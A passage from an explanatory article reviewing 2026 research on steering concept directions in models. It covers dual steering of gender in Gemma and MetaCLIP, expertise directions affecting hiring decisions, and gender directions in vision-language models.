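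In their example, the context "He is my" might continue with "father", "mother" or "friend". An ideal change of gender would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The usual method, which they call Euclidean steering, adds a probe's weights β_W to the context embedding. This can make "friend" more likely partway through the change.

They propose moving the average word vector instead:

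φ(λ) = E[γ | λ], with φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ_W.

By the covariance rule, a small change Δλ in the context embedding moves this average by Cov(γ | λ)Δλ. Each step of dual steering therefore solves

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ_W

for a small ε, then recomputes the covariance, because the probabilities have changed. If the model considers only "father" and "uncle", its predictions don't vary in gender and the equation may have no solution. The researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance so that a step always exists.

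Their Theorem 3.1 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Among all context embeddings with a given probe score, the one closest to the original by this measure, if it exists, lies on the dual steering path. By the same theorem, this embedding also changes the off-target distribution as little as possible. The off-target distribution adds together the probabilities of the two words in each pair, such as "father" and "mother", and lists neutral words such as "friend" separately.

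That second result needs two strong assumptions. The probe must give the exact probability of the concept for every context embedding. The distributions must also be "concept-factorizable", meaning that every counterfactual pair divides its probability in the same proportion. If "mother" has a quarter of the combined probability of "mother" and "father", "aunt" must have a quarter of the combined probability of "aunt" and "uncle".

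For gender and occupation, factorization means statistical independence within a context. The French nouns violate it, since only 20% of the mechanics but 80% of the nurses are women. In that example, dual steering has a different effect from adding (1, −1). If the probe is the unembedding direction for gender, (1, 0), dual steering moves only the first coordinate of the average word vector. The second coordinate encodes the job, so the overall probability of "nurse" stays at 0.50.

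| After raising the share of women to 0.80 | Adding a multiple of (1, −1) | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Nurses among women | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Nurses among men | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Dual steering keeps the overall job distribution fixed by making nurses less common within each gender. This is a side effect on occupation under the definition of entanglement used here, but the desired result by the standard of the 2026 paper, since every mechanic and nurse should keep the same job when the gender changes. The better method depends on whether steering should act like evidence that the person is a woman or like an edit that replaces "he" with "she". A method can meet both standards when the two concepts are independent within the context.

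Park and colleagues tested dual steering in Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, using verb forms and English⇒French as the concepts. They also tested it in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, using changes such as cat⇒dog and carrot⇒broccoli. Both steering methods brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering generally kept the off-target distribution closer to the original.

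One context for Gemma ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering gave much of that probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. In MetaCLIP-2, Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" toward "dog" made an image of a cat and a dog together the best match at intermediate steps, while dual steering changed the best match directly from cats to dogs.

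The researchers measured the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in that distribution's ranking. Dual steering did better on all three measures in the main comparisons. Its advantage in KL divergence is not very surprising, because the method minimizes a closely related divergence. Euclidean steering also did well for several concepts when the probe was the average difference between context embeddings, although the rankings could shift.

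The probe assumption did not hold strictly, because at a given probe score the target concept was usually less probable on the dual steering path than in ordinary test contexts. The experiments also did not include a comparison between dual steering and the whitened directions from the king and queen test. Because the off-target measures combine the two words in each pair, they cannot show whether a second concept changed within one value of the first.

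### Gender and perceived competence

Two other studies from 2026 deal with gender and occupation directly. Fuentes and Mueller studied how three small open models (two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B) represent a user's expertise. They averaged a middle layer's activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by novices. They used the difference as an expertise direction and a prompt's projection onto it as an expertise score.

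They then asked 100 questions for each of 20 professions and changed only what the user said about themselves, for example "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man". Because everything else stayed the same, a reliable difference in the score would come from the stated attribute. Naming a relevant profession raised the score in nearly all professions, so the models' representation of competence does depend on occupation.

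The paper is inconsistent about gender. Its abstract lists gender among the attributes that influence the expertise representation, but the caption to its main results reports no significant differences by gender or race. Separate plots show gender differences that vary by profession and model. The evidence for income is firmer because describing the user as "low income" or "high income" also changed the reading level of the answers.

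Fuentes and Mueller also steered along the expertise direction. In a hiring task, each model output yes or no for résumés submitted for an IT position. The names on the résumés suggested the candidates' gender and race.

| Model | Hired, steered toward expertise | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
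| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The expertise direction affected Llama's hiring decisions, but the effect may not be specific to expertise. Directions for collaboration and adaptability also changed the decisions, and most of the work-related directions had high cosine similarity with one another.

The Llama results also show why an association cannot replace an intervention. Steering Llama away from expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half, even though the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores on average than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16). From the scores alone, one would have expected this steering to raise the hiring rate.

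Neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores in the hiring task differed significantly by gender or race, so these results do not establish an effect of gender on hiring. In Gemma-2-9B, the hiring rates were 76.6% for white women and 80.2% for white men, with margins of error of about eight points. The study also did not steer the model along a gender direction, so it does not test whether gender and competence are entangled.

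### Gender directions in vision-language models

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied the opposite influence, how an occupational setting affects a model's guess about gender. They generated 60 images of faceless or obscured people for each of 15 occupations and asked four open models to guess "male" or "female". Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 67% of the nurses and none of the firefighters. Each of the four models called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

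For each image patch, the researchers found the 20 male or female words nearest to its activation and averaged their genders, counting male words as −1 and female words as +1. The average leaned female throughout the network for nurses and makeup artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, but much of this signal had disappeared by the last layer, and the models mostly answered "male".

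These layer-by-layer scores are associations. The images differ in setting, clothing and pose as well as occupation, so any of these could explain the differences in score. One experiment isolated the effect of color on the gender score by changing only the color of a garment. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones.

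Marin-Llobet and colleagues also removed a gender direction from Qwen2-VL's image-patch activations at layer 16, then repeated the question for 20 images per occupation.

| Occupation | "Female" answers before | "Female" answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

With only 20 images, "female" answers fell from 13 to 6 for nurses and from 10 to 8 for librarians. A second intervention gave clearer results. Adding a female direction, estimated from pictures of visibly female and male people, raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the share by only a few percentage points.

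In both experiments, intervening on a gender direction changed the model's answer about gender. Removing the direction also shrank the gap between nurses and firefighters, which suggests that the setting influences this answer partly through that direction. But neither experiment measured whether changing gender changed the model's judgment of the person's job.

A test for entanglement could start with the same steering method. A researcher would steer the model toward "female" on images where both gender and job are unclear, and ask it for both. If "nurse" became more common overall but its odds against "surgeon" stayed the same among people described as women and among those described as men, correlation would be enough to explain the increase. If the odds changed within each gender, the steering direction would be entangled with occupation. The images used to estimate the direction would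 need the same mix of jobs for men and women, so that the estimate does not pick up occupation.
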